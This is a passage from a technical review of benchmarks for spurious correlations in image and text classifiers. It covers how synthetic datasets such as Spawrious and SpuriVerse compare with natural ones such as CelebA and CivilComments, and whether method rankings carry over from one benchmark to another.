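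Other researchers have used many more than four classes. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces Animals MetaCoCo, which has 26 classes of animal and eight types of background for each. But it has a different purpose, which is to test whether a model can detect images that belong to none of the classes it knows.

### Photorealism and graded difficulty

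The birds in Waterbirds are visibly pasted onto their backgrounds. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* to have photorealistic images whose backgrounds they could still choose. They used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to generate 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as snow or jungle. Each prompt specified the breed and location, and could also specify the fur colour, pose and time of day. They captioned every picture with a second model and discarded those whose captions lacked important words such as "dog", though a check for "dog" would not catch a dog of the wrong breed.

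Spawrious has two kinds of correlation. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in another. The remaining images of all breeds share one background. At test time, each breed appears against a background it never had in training, usually one paired with another breed.

In the many-to-many version, two breeds appear against two backgrounds, the other two breeds appear against two other backgrounds, and the test set swaps the pairs. The training set has no exceptions to this pattern, so a method has no minority groups to upweight. Group DRO can only balance the training environments, which is a different task from the one it performs on Waterbirds.

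With a ResNet-50, the average accuracy over all six datasets was 70.2% for ERM, 72.6% for Group DRO and 71.9% for IRM. CORAL, which penalizes differences in the statistics of a network's features between environments, did best at 77.5%. The ranking also depended on the network. MMD-AAE came first with the smaller ResNet-18, at 71.9%, but with the ResNet-50 it was almost level with ERM at the bottom of the ranking.

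Lynch and colleagues made easy, medium and hard versions of each kind of correlation by trying different combinations of breeds and backgrounds and grading them by how well ERM did. They offer no theoretical reason for the differences, and the grades don't always hold for other networks. In the many-to-many version, ERM with ResNet-18 scored lower on hard (47.0%) than on medium (51.4%), but with ResNet-50 it scored higher on hard (58.7%) than on medium (53.1%). Choosing hard combinations because ERM did badly on them may also make other methods look better relative to ERM than they are, since some of ERM's poor results will have been due to chance.

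Comparing results on Waterbirds and Spawrious does not isolate the effect of photorealism. Spawrious has more classes and a different kind of test set, and Lynch and colleagues did not make a less realistic version for comparison. Photorealism is therefore only one possible reason a method might do well on Waterbirds and badly on Spawrious.

### Real failures with synthetic counterparts

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. They learn from enormous collections of images and text, so nobody can list the groups in their training data or choose a correlation to test in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore worked backwards from mistakes. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

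1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases.
3. GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions for each case, one with the misleading feature and one without. If an umbrella had made a sunny day look rainy, for example, both scenes would be sunny but only one would contain an umbrella.
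4. Stable Diffusion generated ten images from each description.
5. They kept the 124 cases in which the misleading feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

Each case in the benchmark consists of the original question and the ten synthetic images that contain the misleading feature.

The last step is a weak filter because, with ten images of each kind, a gap of 30 points is only three images. If a feature had no effect, a model that got half of all the images right would still show a gap that large about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would show one about a third of the time. So some of the 124 cases may not be real shortcuts, although they had already passed a human check.

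None of the 15 models tested beat random guessing on the original questions, where guessing would score 40.7% and the best models scored 37.9%. Scores are low partly because GPT-4o's errors determined which questions entered the benchmark. GPT-4o got 15.3% of the original questions right but 47.0% of the synthetic ones, the third-highest score. The models include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

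SpuriVerse also directly tests whether synthetic data can help with real correlations. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some cases and tested them on others, so the test correlations were new to the models. In the table, "ordinary questions" are random questions from the same source benchmarks.

| Fine-tuned on | Unseen real cases, Llama | Unseen real cases, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
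|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Real cases | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on synthetic images helped a great deal with unseen real cases. Each test split has only about 25 of these cases, so one question is worth about four points, but gains of 38 and 43 points over five splits are too large for that to explain. Fine-tuning in general can't explain them either, since training on ordinary questions helped little or not at all. Training on synthetic images helped more than training on real cases, but there were ten times as many synthetic images, so the comparison doesn't show that each one is more useful than a real case.

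Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models normally rely on shortcuts for some of their accuracy and lose it when they stop. Alternatively, the models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. This would help on SpuriVerse, where the answer suggested by the misleading feature is always wrong, but hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. A classifier can similarly do well on the original Colored MNIST test set by predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests. Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated images without the misleading feature could help tell the two explanations apart.

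### How far the objection goes

A mechanism found in an artificial dataset can be real even if the size of its effect doesn't transfer. Attributes that a model learns slowly hurt JTT severely on SpuCoMNIST and moderately on SpuCoSun, but Joshi and colleagues explain both results by saying that the first model's errors no longer pick out the minority groups. Although practitioners can't use the 32.5% from SpuCoMNIST as a forecast, they can apply this explanation by checking how quickly a first model learns the attribute before they rely on JTT.

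The objection also applies to natural benchmarks. In its usual form, CelebA has two labels, one spurious attribute and four groups, like Waterbirds. It is a single sample, and the values of its other features depend on the portraits and annotations it happens to contain. Those values could be more typical than the ones a benchmark builder would choose, but this needs evidence too. CelebA and CivilComments also have other defects.

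A builder can control the correlation without keeping everything else simple. UrbanCars, SpuCoMNIST, SpuCoSun and Spawrious are all synthetic, and each restores something that Waterbirds lacks. The second premise therefore applies more to the older synthetic benchmarks than to synthetic benchmarks in general.

However, benchmark builders can't restore an attribute they haven't thought of. Li and colleagues found the watermark by examining ImageNet and a network trained on it, and Yang, Lee and colleagues found their 124 cases by starting from a model's errors on real questions. Probably no one would design a benchmark around a link between cartons and Chinese characters without first seeing it in collected data.

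## What CelebA and CivilComments measure

Nobody planned the correlations in CelebA and CivilComments, so a low score on them seems to show that a model relied on a spurious correlation under realistic conditions. The slides introducing *WILDS*, which includes CivilComments, reflect this view. They list Waterbirds and Colored MNIST under "synthetic perturbations" and present WILDS, with its real-world shifts, as the alternative.

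This assumes that the low score comes from the correlation and not, for example, from a rare label. It also assumes that the test data differ from the training data in such a way that relying on the correlation lowers the score. A naturally occurring correlation doesn't guarantee either.

### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues built a collection of benchmarks called SubpopBench to study subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of groups between training and use. They treat each input as a set of core features, which represent the label, plus one or more attributes. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

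$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor describes how well the core features indicate the label, and Yang and colleagues assume that it stays the same in new data. The second is the contribution of the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. Their four basic types of shift affect the second or third factor:

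| Shift | In training | In testing | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value is much more common with one label than overall | It is equally common with every label | Too much confidence in that label when the value appears |
| Attribute imbalance | With the same label, one attribute value is much more common than another | Both values are equally common | Less confidence when the rare value appears |
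| Class imbalance | One label is much more common than another | Both labels are equally common | Too much preference for the common label |
| Attribute generalization | An attribute value never appears | It does appear | Has to handle a value it has never seen |

Half of the twelve datasets in SubpopBench combine several types of subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues mark only four as having a spurious correlation: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays. CelebA also has class imbalance. They mark CivilComments as having attribute and class imbalance but no spurious correlation.

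That is surprising for a dataset in which 28.4% of comments mentioning homosexual people are toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. The formula doesn't explain it, because P(*a* | *y*, *x_core*) always equals P(*a* | *x_core*) when the core features fully determine the label. Read literally, the formula implies that even Waterbirds has no spurious correlation.

Without the core features, the ratio becomes P(*a* | *y*) / P(*a*), which equals P(*y* | *a*) / P(*y*). It is 3.6 for toxicity and mentions of homosexual people, 3.7 for waterbirds and water backgrounds, and 1.6 for blond hair and women. By this measure, one correlation in CivilComments is about as strong as the one in Waterbirds and stronger than the one in CelebA.

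The mark is probably missing because Yang and colleagues measure correlation strength by mutual information, which averages over the whole dataset. A strong correlation with a rarely mentioned identity therefore adds little. If so, the missing mark means that identities and toxicity are weakly correlated on average, though some individual correlations are strong.

The types also overlap. Blond women outnumber blond men in CelebA's training set by 16 to 1, which fits the formula for attribute imbalance, but Yang and colleagues don't mark CelebA as having it.

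### A low score without a spurious correlation

Class imbalance alone can produce a low worst-group score. For example, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and that a fifth of both the toxic and the harmless comments mention an identity, so identity and toxicity are unrelated. A classifier ignores identities and gives each comment a hostility score. The scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 for toxic comments and −1 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

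The classifier makes the fewest mistakes when it labels a comment toxic only if the comment is more likely toxic than not. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one, so a toxic label requires a score above ln(9)/2, or about 1.10. If both labels were equally common, the best threshold would be 0.

| Group | Comments | Accuracy, threshold 1.10 | Accuracy, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mentions an identity | 200 | 46% | 84% |
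| Toxic, no identity | 800 | 46% | 84% |
| Harmless, mentions an identity | 1,800 | 98% | 84% |
| Harmless, no identity | 7,200 | 98% | 84% |
| Average accuracy | 10,000 | 93% | 84% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 46% | 84% |

Training with ERM moves the classifier toward the first threshold, and class reweighting moves it toward the second. A researcher who saw only the worst-group scores might conclude that reweighting had removed the model's reliance on identities, even though the model never relied on them.

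Comparing accuracy across all the groups helps distinguish the effects of class imbalance from those of a spurious correlation. Class imbalance lowers accuracy equally for all comments with the rare label, whether or not they mention an identity. In Waterbirds, by contrast, Liu and colleagues' ERM model was 26 points less accurate on landbirds when they appeared on water, and 24 points less accurate on waterbirds when they appeared on land. The rarity of waterbirds can't explain these gaps, because each is between birds of the same type.

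Class imbalance and the spurious correlation both seem to contribute to low worst-group accuracy on CelebA. In Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points. The best method in Bell and colleagues' experiments, deep feature reweighting, used group labels and reached 87.8%, about 30 points above Yang and colleagues' ERM score. Class balancing therefore closes less than half of that gap, though this is a rough estimate because the scores come from different papers and settings.

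The attribute itself is questionable too, since *Male* records only perceived gender.

### Versions of CivilComments

Researchers use the name "CivilComments" for several benchmarks with different groups and sizes. The WILDS version has 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two toxicity labels. Other researchers merge the identities into one attribute, whether a comment mentions any of them, and get four groups that don't overlap.

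Merging groups can change a score substantially even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 75% of 1,000 harmless comments about LGBTQ people and 92% of 4,000 harmless comments about Christians. The lower accuracy is 75% if these are separate groups, but if they are merged, the combined group's accuracy is 88.6%.

Merging groups usually hides failures in this way, but a merged score can also be lower than a separate one. A comment that mentions several identities counts once in each overlapping group but only once in the merged group. Merging therefore gives these comments less weight, which can lower the score if the classifier does well on them.

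The overlap also affects training. Group DRO, as defined at the start, puts each example in exactly one group. To use it on the WILDS version, a researcher has to divide the comments differently, so the method doesn't directly minimize the worst loss over the groups used for scoring.

Versions of CivilComments also differ in size. SubpopBench's version has 148,304 training examples, 24,278 validation examples and 71,854 test examples. The total of 244,436 is a little more than half of the 450,000 comments for which Borkan and colleagues collected identity annotations. The largest training group has 31,282 examples and the smallest has 1,003. Small groups are harder to learn, so the same method may score higher on a version with more examples of a rare group.

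Two CivilComments scores are therefore comparable only if they share the same groups, data split, network and amount of group information available to the method. The scores from Bell and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions, because Bell and colleagues followed the SubpopBench procedure. Neither set is comparable with scores from WILDS or from a version with four groups.

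Small differences in accuracy mean little, even within one version of the dataset. The smallest WILDS test group has 520 comments, so an accuracy of 70% on that group has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points.

### Two entry tests

Bell and colleagues propose two tests that a benchmark should pass before researchers use it to compare methods. *ERM failure* requires ordinary training (ERM) to produce unequal accuracies across groups, measured as the standard deviation of the model's group accuracies. *Discriminative power* requires different methods to get different scores, measured as the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. A third test, *convergent validity*, concerns agreement between benchmarks.

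| Benchmark | ERM failure | Discriminative power |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.61 points | 13.90 points |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 |
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails both tests. CelebA and CivilComments score higher than Waterbirds on both, so neither natural benchmark is too easy or too uniform to be useful.

However, the tests don't identify why the groups differ. The toy example has no spurious correlation, but its four group accuracies at the first threshold have a standard deviation of 26 points, more than CelebA's. The example would also have discriminative power, because methods that balance the classes would score far above those that don't.

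Real benchmarks show the same problem. CheXpert has some of the highest values, 31.52 for ERM failure and 22.94 for discriminative power, although Yang and colleagues mark it as having only attribute and class imbalance. Animals vs. Plants passes both tests, with 6.47 and 2.96, even though Bell and colleagues designed it to have no practical spurious correlation. They rely on convergent validity to rule out the benchmark.

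The boundary between passing and failing is also unclear. ImageNetBG's discriminative power is only 0.8 points below that of Animals vs. Plants. If ImageNetBG's 4,050 test images divide evenly among its nine classes, an accuracy of about 77% on one class has a standard error of 2.0 points. Sampling error alone could therefore explain much of the spread between methods on this dataset.

Low discriminative power can also mean that every method does equally badly. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't expect it to matter in practice, since ERM is one of the methods they compare.

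### When a shift exposes a spurious correlation

A natural benchmark may also fail to penalize models that rely on a spurious correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If most patients with collapsed lungs in the test data also have tubes, the shortcut will keep working.

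*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this kind of reliance. Domain generalization is the attempt to make models work on data from sources they were not trained on. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), describes one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation in the new data must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

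Colored MNIST shows what "weak enough" means. Consider the training environment in which colour is right 90% of the time, and three classifiers that read every digit perfectly. One uses only shape, one uses only colour, and one picks shape or colour at random for each image. The first row gives their accuracies on data like the training data, and the others give their accuracies when the correlation changes:

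| How often colour matches the label | Shape only | Half shape, half colour | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

At 80%, the correlation is weaker than in training, but the classifier that relies most on colour still does best. Relying on colour becomes harmful only when colour is right less often than shape, which here means below 75%. Taking test data from a different source doesn't ensure that a correlation will weaken this much.

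At 80%, the classifiers in the table show *accuracy on the line*, a common pattern in which models that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate on data from new sources. The pattern reverses at 50% and 10%. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They call a benchmark that shows the pattern misspecified, because its test data don't penalize the shortcuts it is supposed to detect.

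This inference requires models that differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. Suppose every network follows colour on half of the images, and the networks differ only in how well they recognise digits. Those that recognise digits better will score higher on both kinds of data, so the benchmark will show accuracy on the line. Yet when colour matches the label only 10% of the time, even a network that recognises digits perfectly would lose 32.5 points by using colour.

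Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues tested datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, two collections of domain generalization benchmarks. They found that most show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified. According to Stanford HAI, they also tested CivilComments and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too.

The original Colored MNIST meets the workshop paper's condition by design, because the correlation between colour and label reverses in its test environment. Waterbirds does too, because its test backgrounds give no information about the birds. But in CelebA's official test set, the correlation is almost the same as in training. Blond men make up 0.9% of the images in both sets, so a model that associates blond hair with women would lose little average accuracy.

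Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem by scoring blond men separately, where every image goes against the correlation. It also avoids the problem in CivilComments, whose groups likewise have similar proportions in training and testing. Both benchmarks can therefore detect reliance on the attributes that researchers annotated, but may miss reliance on unannotated cues.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without any action by a benchmark builder. Such an event would provide test data in which a natural correlation no longer holds, and that data might expose a shortcut nobody had thought to annotate.

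### Failures hidden in an average

A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line overall can still contain many examples on which the pattern reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them. It doesn't need attribute labels and works in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same sources.
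2. Record which examples from new sources each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix the size of the subset to look for, then search for the examples that make the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy as low as possible.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

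$$\text{corr}(acc_{ID},\, acc_{OOD}^{s}) + \lambda\,(S - \lVert s \rVert_1)^2$$

The first term is the correlation, across all the models, between accuracy on familiar, in-distribution (ID) data and accuracy on the selected new, out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The second term penalizes any difference between the total weight and the chosen subset size *S*. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal.

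| Dataset | Examples from new sources | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four datasets) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
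| PACS (objects in four artistic styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.60 in the selected 77% of examples from the new source, but 0.86 when the remaining 23% were included.

A search this flexible might find odd subsets in any dataset, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Correlations were near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often, so OODSelect wasn't just collecting hard images. The reversal in the chest X-rays also persisted, though its strength changed, when the models used for checking came from different network families than those used for the search.

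It is less certain that spurious correlations cause the reversals, because class imbalance could also produce one. In the toy example, raising the threshold from 0 to 1.10 increases average accuracy from 84% to 93% but lowers accuracy on toxic comments from 84% to 46%. If models differ mainly in how readily they call a comment toxic, those with higher overall accuracy will have lower accuracy on toxic comments. A subset made up of toxic comments and easy comments that every model classifies correctly would then show a reversal.

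This explanation doesn't fit the chest X-rays well. Images labeled "No Finding" make up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the whole, so the label proportions are almost the same. The subset has a higher share of patients with certain pleural conditions (68% against 61%) and a different mix of sexes and races. The same check is even more important for CivilComments, because toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones.

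The result also depends on which models are compared. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the benchmarks' data, and found positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected images. They don't take this as evidence that the models are robust, because both kinds of data may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

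The CivilComments result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' decision not to mark the dataset for spurious correlation. They consider how eight annotated identities relate to toxicity, while OODSelect can detect the effects of any feature of a comment, including its dialect or topic. If such features cause the reversal, a method could score well on all 16 identity groups and still rely on a shortcut that affects thousands of comments.

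## Whether method rankings carry over

Developers can rarely try every method on a new dataset, so they usually choose one that did well on a benchmark. That works only if the methods rank in roughly the same order on the benchmark and on the new data. Researchers have run many of the same methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, so comparing the rankings on these three datasets gives a partial check.

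### Winner, order and gain

The claim that rankings carry over from one benchmark to another can mean several things:

- the same method comes first on both;
- both put the methods in a similar order;
- a method improves on ERM by a similar amount on both.

The same method can rank first on two benchmarks while most of the other methods rank differently. The full ranking can also be the same on both benchmarks even though the best method gains 30 points over ERM on one and 3 points on the other.

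Rank agreement measures how similar the order is. If *n* methods have the scores *u_i* on one benchmark and *v_i* on another, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}}$$

It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and around 0 if they have no linear relation. Because it uses the size of the differences, one extreme score can change it a great deal. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the scores. Without ties, it simplifies to

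$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d_i* is the difference between a method's ranks on the two benchmarks. With only a few ties, the simpler formula is still accurate to about 0.01, so all the Spearman correlations below use it.

Method rankings could differ between Waterbirds and CelebA for reasons other than the synthetic correlation in Waterbirds, because any two benchmarks, even two natural ones, differ in many ways. The correlation's synthetic origin is a plausible explanation only if rankings agree clearly less between synthetic and natural benchmarks than between pairs of natural ones.

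### Scores with group labels in training

Bell and colleagues measured agreement with results that Yang and colleagues published in 2023. These results cover 19 methods, which could use group labels in both training and validation. For each method, Yang and colleagues picked the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set, to show the best performance the method could reach.

Many of the 19 methods come from research on imbalanced classes. ReSample and ReWeight are the resampling and reweighting methods described earlier, and SqrtReWeight is a milder version of ReWeight. CBLoss, BSoftmax, LDAM and Focal change the loss function. ReWeightCRT retrains the classifier with reweighting instead of resampling. CVaRDRO concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, and MMD is meant to make a network's features similar in every domain.

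The published scores give these Pearson correlations:

| | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| CelebA | | 0.72 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| CivilComments | | | 0.32 | −0.04 |

The method rankings on CelebA and CivilComments agree with each other much better than either agrees with the ranking on Waterbirds. This is the best evidence in these results that the origin of a spurious correlation matters, and it is surprising because CelebA consists of portraits and CivilComments of text. But MultiNLI's spurious correlation also occurs naturally, and its ranking agrees with the CivilComments ranking less well than the Waterbirds ranking does. Correlations between rankings range from 0.32 to 0.72 among the three natural datasets, and from 0.38 to 0.45 between Waterbirds and each of them.

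The low correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA also depends heavily on MMD, which scored 83.9% on Waterbirds but only 24.4% on CelebA. Without MMD, the correlation rises from 0.38 to 0.70, close to the 0.73 between CelebA and CivilComments. The correlation between Waterbirds and CivilComments remains lower, at 0.55.

Bell and colleagues drew attention to the negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++. Waterbirds' synthetic origin can't explain it, because CelebA's correlation with NICO++ is just as negative. The Waterbirds correlation also depends on a single method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which came first on Waterbirds with 91.0% and second from last on NICO++ with 23.7%. Without DFR, the correlation is 0.18.

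NICO++ may be too imprecise to rank methods by worst-group accuracy. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% there, with no variation between runs. That would be unlikely in a large group, so the worst groups probably contain only a handful of test images.

### The same winner

With group labels, DFR has the highest worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds, which is synthetic, and CelebA, which is natural. LISA has the highest on CivilComments, which is also natural, so the best method differs even between the two natural benchmarks.

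This test is too strict, because the winner can change even when researchers repeat the same benchmark. Bell and colleagues ran the methods again with Yang and colleagues' procedure, but selected models by validation accuracy instead of test accuracy:

| Benchmark | Winner in the 2023 results | Winner in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DFR (91.0%) | LISA (87.0%) |
| CelebA | DFR (90.4%) | DFR (87.8%) |
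| CivilComments | LISA (73.7%) | Group DRO (72.5%) |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO (76.0%) | Group DRO (75.6%) |
| MetaShift | MMD (85.9%) | ReSample (80.0%) |
| ImageNetBG | Mixup (82.4%) | CRT (78.2%) |
| NICO++ | CRT (43.3%) | Focal (37.8%) |

The best-performing method stayed the same on only two of these seven benchmarks. So when different methods perform best on two datasets, that is weak evidence that the datasets suit different methods.

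### An example without group labels

Yang and colleagues also report results for methods that had no group labels in training or validation, which they consider the hardest but most realistic setting. The calculation below covers 16 methods. It excludes IRM and MMD, which need group labels, and LISA, which duplicates Mixup in this setting. Each cell shows a method's worst-group accuracy, with its rank in brackets. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.

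| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | *d*², Waterbirds and CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 89.0 (1) | 73.7 (2) | 64.4 (6) | 1 |
| Mixup | 77.5 (2) | 57.8 (11) | 65.8 (4) | 81 |
| CRT | 76.3 (3.5) | 69.6 (5) | 67.8 (2) | 2.25 |
| ReWeightCRT | 76.3 (3.5) | 70.7 (3) | 64.7 (5) | 0.25 |
| CVaRDRO | 75.5 (5) | 60.2 (10) | 62.9 (8) | 25 |
| LfF | 75.0 (6) | 53.0 (15) | 42.2 (15) | 81 |
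| CBLoss | 74.4 (7) | 65.4 (9) | 67.3 (3) | 4 |
| BSoftmax | 74.1 (8) | 69.6 (5) | 58.3 (13) | 9 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 (9) | 68.3 (7) | 61.5 (10) | 4 |
| ReWeight | 71.9 (10) | 69.6 (5) | 59.3 (12) | 25 |
| Focal | 71.6 (11) | 56.9 (14) | 61.9 (9) | 9 |
| JTT | 71.2 (12) | 48.3 (16) | 51.0 (14) | 16 |
| SqrtReWeight | 71.0 (13) | 66.9 (8) | 68.6 (1) | 25 |
| LDAM | 70.9 (14) | 57.0 (13) | 28.4 (16) | 1 |
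| ReSample | 70.0 (15) | 74.1 (1) | 61.0 (11) | 196 |
| ERM | 69.1 (16) | 57.6 (12) | 63.2 (7) | 16 |

The last column adds up to 495.5, so the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 495.5}{16 \times 255} = 0.27$$

The same calculation gives 0.38 for Waterbirds and CivilComments and 0.34 for CelebA and CivilComments. The value for the two natural benchmarks, CelebA and CivilComments, falls between the values for the two pairs that include the synthetic benchmark, Waterbirds. These results are therefore no evidence that natural benchmarks agree better with each other than with a synthetic one.

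However, 16 methods are too few to measure agreement precisely:

| Pair | Spearman correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.27 | −0.26 to 0.68 |
| Waterbirds and CivilComments | 0.38 | −0.14 to 0.74 |
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.34 | −0.19 to 0.71 |

With this many methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the three does. The data therefore can't rule out a considerable difference between the pairs, in either direction. Removing a single method can also change a correlation substantially. ReSample contributes 196 of the 495.5, and without it the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is 0.50.

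Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They assume that the methods are independent, but several are closely related, such as CRT and ReWeightCRT. Adding five more versions of reweighting would raise the number of methods to 21 but provide little more evidence about whether rankings carry over.

Noise in the scores also lowers the correlations. Ten of the 16 methods score between 70.0% and 75.0% on Waterbirds. The worst group there has 642 test images, so a score of about 72% has a standard error of 1.8 points. The order of these ten methods is therefore partly due to chance. Two benchmarks that would agree well with unlimited test data can show low agreement as a result.

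### Why group labels raise agreement

Agreement is much higher when the same 16 methods have group labels:

| Pair | No group labels | Group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Waterbirds and CivilComments | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.34 | 0.76 |

All these figures are Spearman correlations. Method rankings on Waterbirds now correlate with those on CelebA as strongly as rankings on CivilComments do. If the comparison includes all 19 methods with group labels, the natural pair, CelebA and CivilComments, again has the highest correlation, at 0.78, against 0.59 and 0.60 for the pairs with Waterbirds. The apparent advantage of natural benchmarks depends on whether the comparison includes IRM, LISA and MMD.

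Most of the agreement comes from the same ten methods taking the top ten places on both CelebA and CivilComments when group labels are provided. These are Group DRO, LISA, DFR and seven methods for imbalanced data. On CelebA, they score 13 to 29 points higher with group labels than without them. Mixup and LfF, which don't use the labels in training, score the same there in both settings. Eight of the ten methods are also in the top ten on Waterbirds, where MMD and Mixup replace ReSample and BSoftmax.

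Rankings within this group of ten are much less consistent across benchmarks. The Spearman correlation is 0.53 between Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.05 between Waterbirds and CivilComments, and −0.22 between CelebA and CivilComments. With only ten methods, and less variation among them because they were picked for their high scores, these figures don't show that the rankings on the natural benchmarks really differ. But they also give no reason to use CelebA to choose between, say, CBLoss and LISA for a text classifier.

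The advice to use group labels if they are available is thus the main result that carries over between the three benchmarks. A ranking on any of them is much less informative for a developer who has no group labels or is choosing only among methods that use them.

### The same gain over ERM

Correlations say nothing about the size of a method's improvement. Subtracting ERM's score from every method's score changes neither the Pearson nor the Spearman correlation, so gains need a separate comparison:

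| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that beat ERM, group labels | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Median gain, group labels | 9.2 points | 20.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Methods that beat ERM, no group labels | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Median gain, no group labels | 5.0 points | 9.3 points | −1.3 points |

Every method beats ERM on Waterbirds in both settings, but most of the methods without group labels do worse than ERM on CivilComments. LfF gains 6 points on Waterbirds and loses 21 on CivilComments.

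CelebA, whose spurious correlation occurs naturally, doesn't predict the gains on CivilComments either. Its median gains are larger than those on the synthetic Waterbirds, and so further from those on CivilComments. ReSample, the best method on CelebA without group labels, gains 16.5 points there but loses 2.2 on CivilComments.

The Waterbirds results also overstate how reliably the methods help, because ERM's score is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs, the largest of any method on that benchmark. If ERM had scored 73.8%, one standard deviation higher, only eight of the 15 methods without group labels would have beaten it.

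### Agreement and difficulty

Bell and colleagues tried to explain why benchmarks rank methods differently without relying on whether the correlation is synthetic or natural. They argue that two benchmarks should rank methods similarly if their spurious correlations make the tasks harder by similar amounts, as measured by K. This is their test of convergent validity, the third property they look for in a benchmark.

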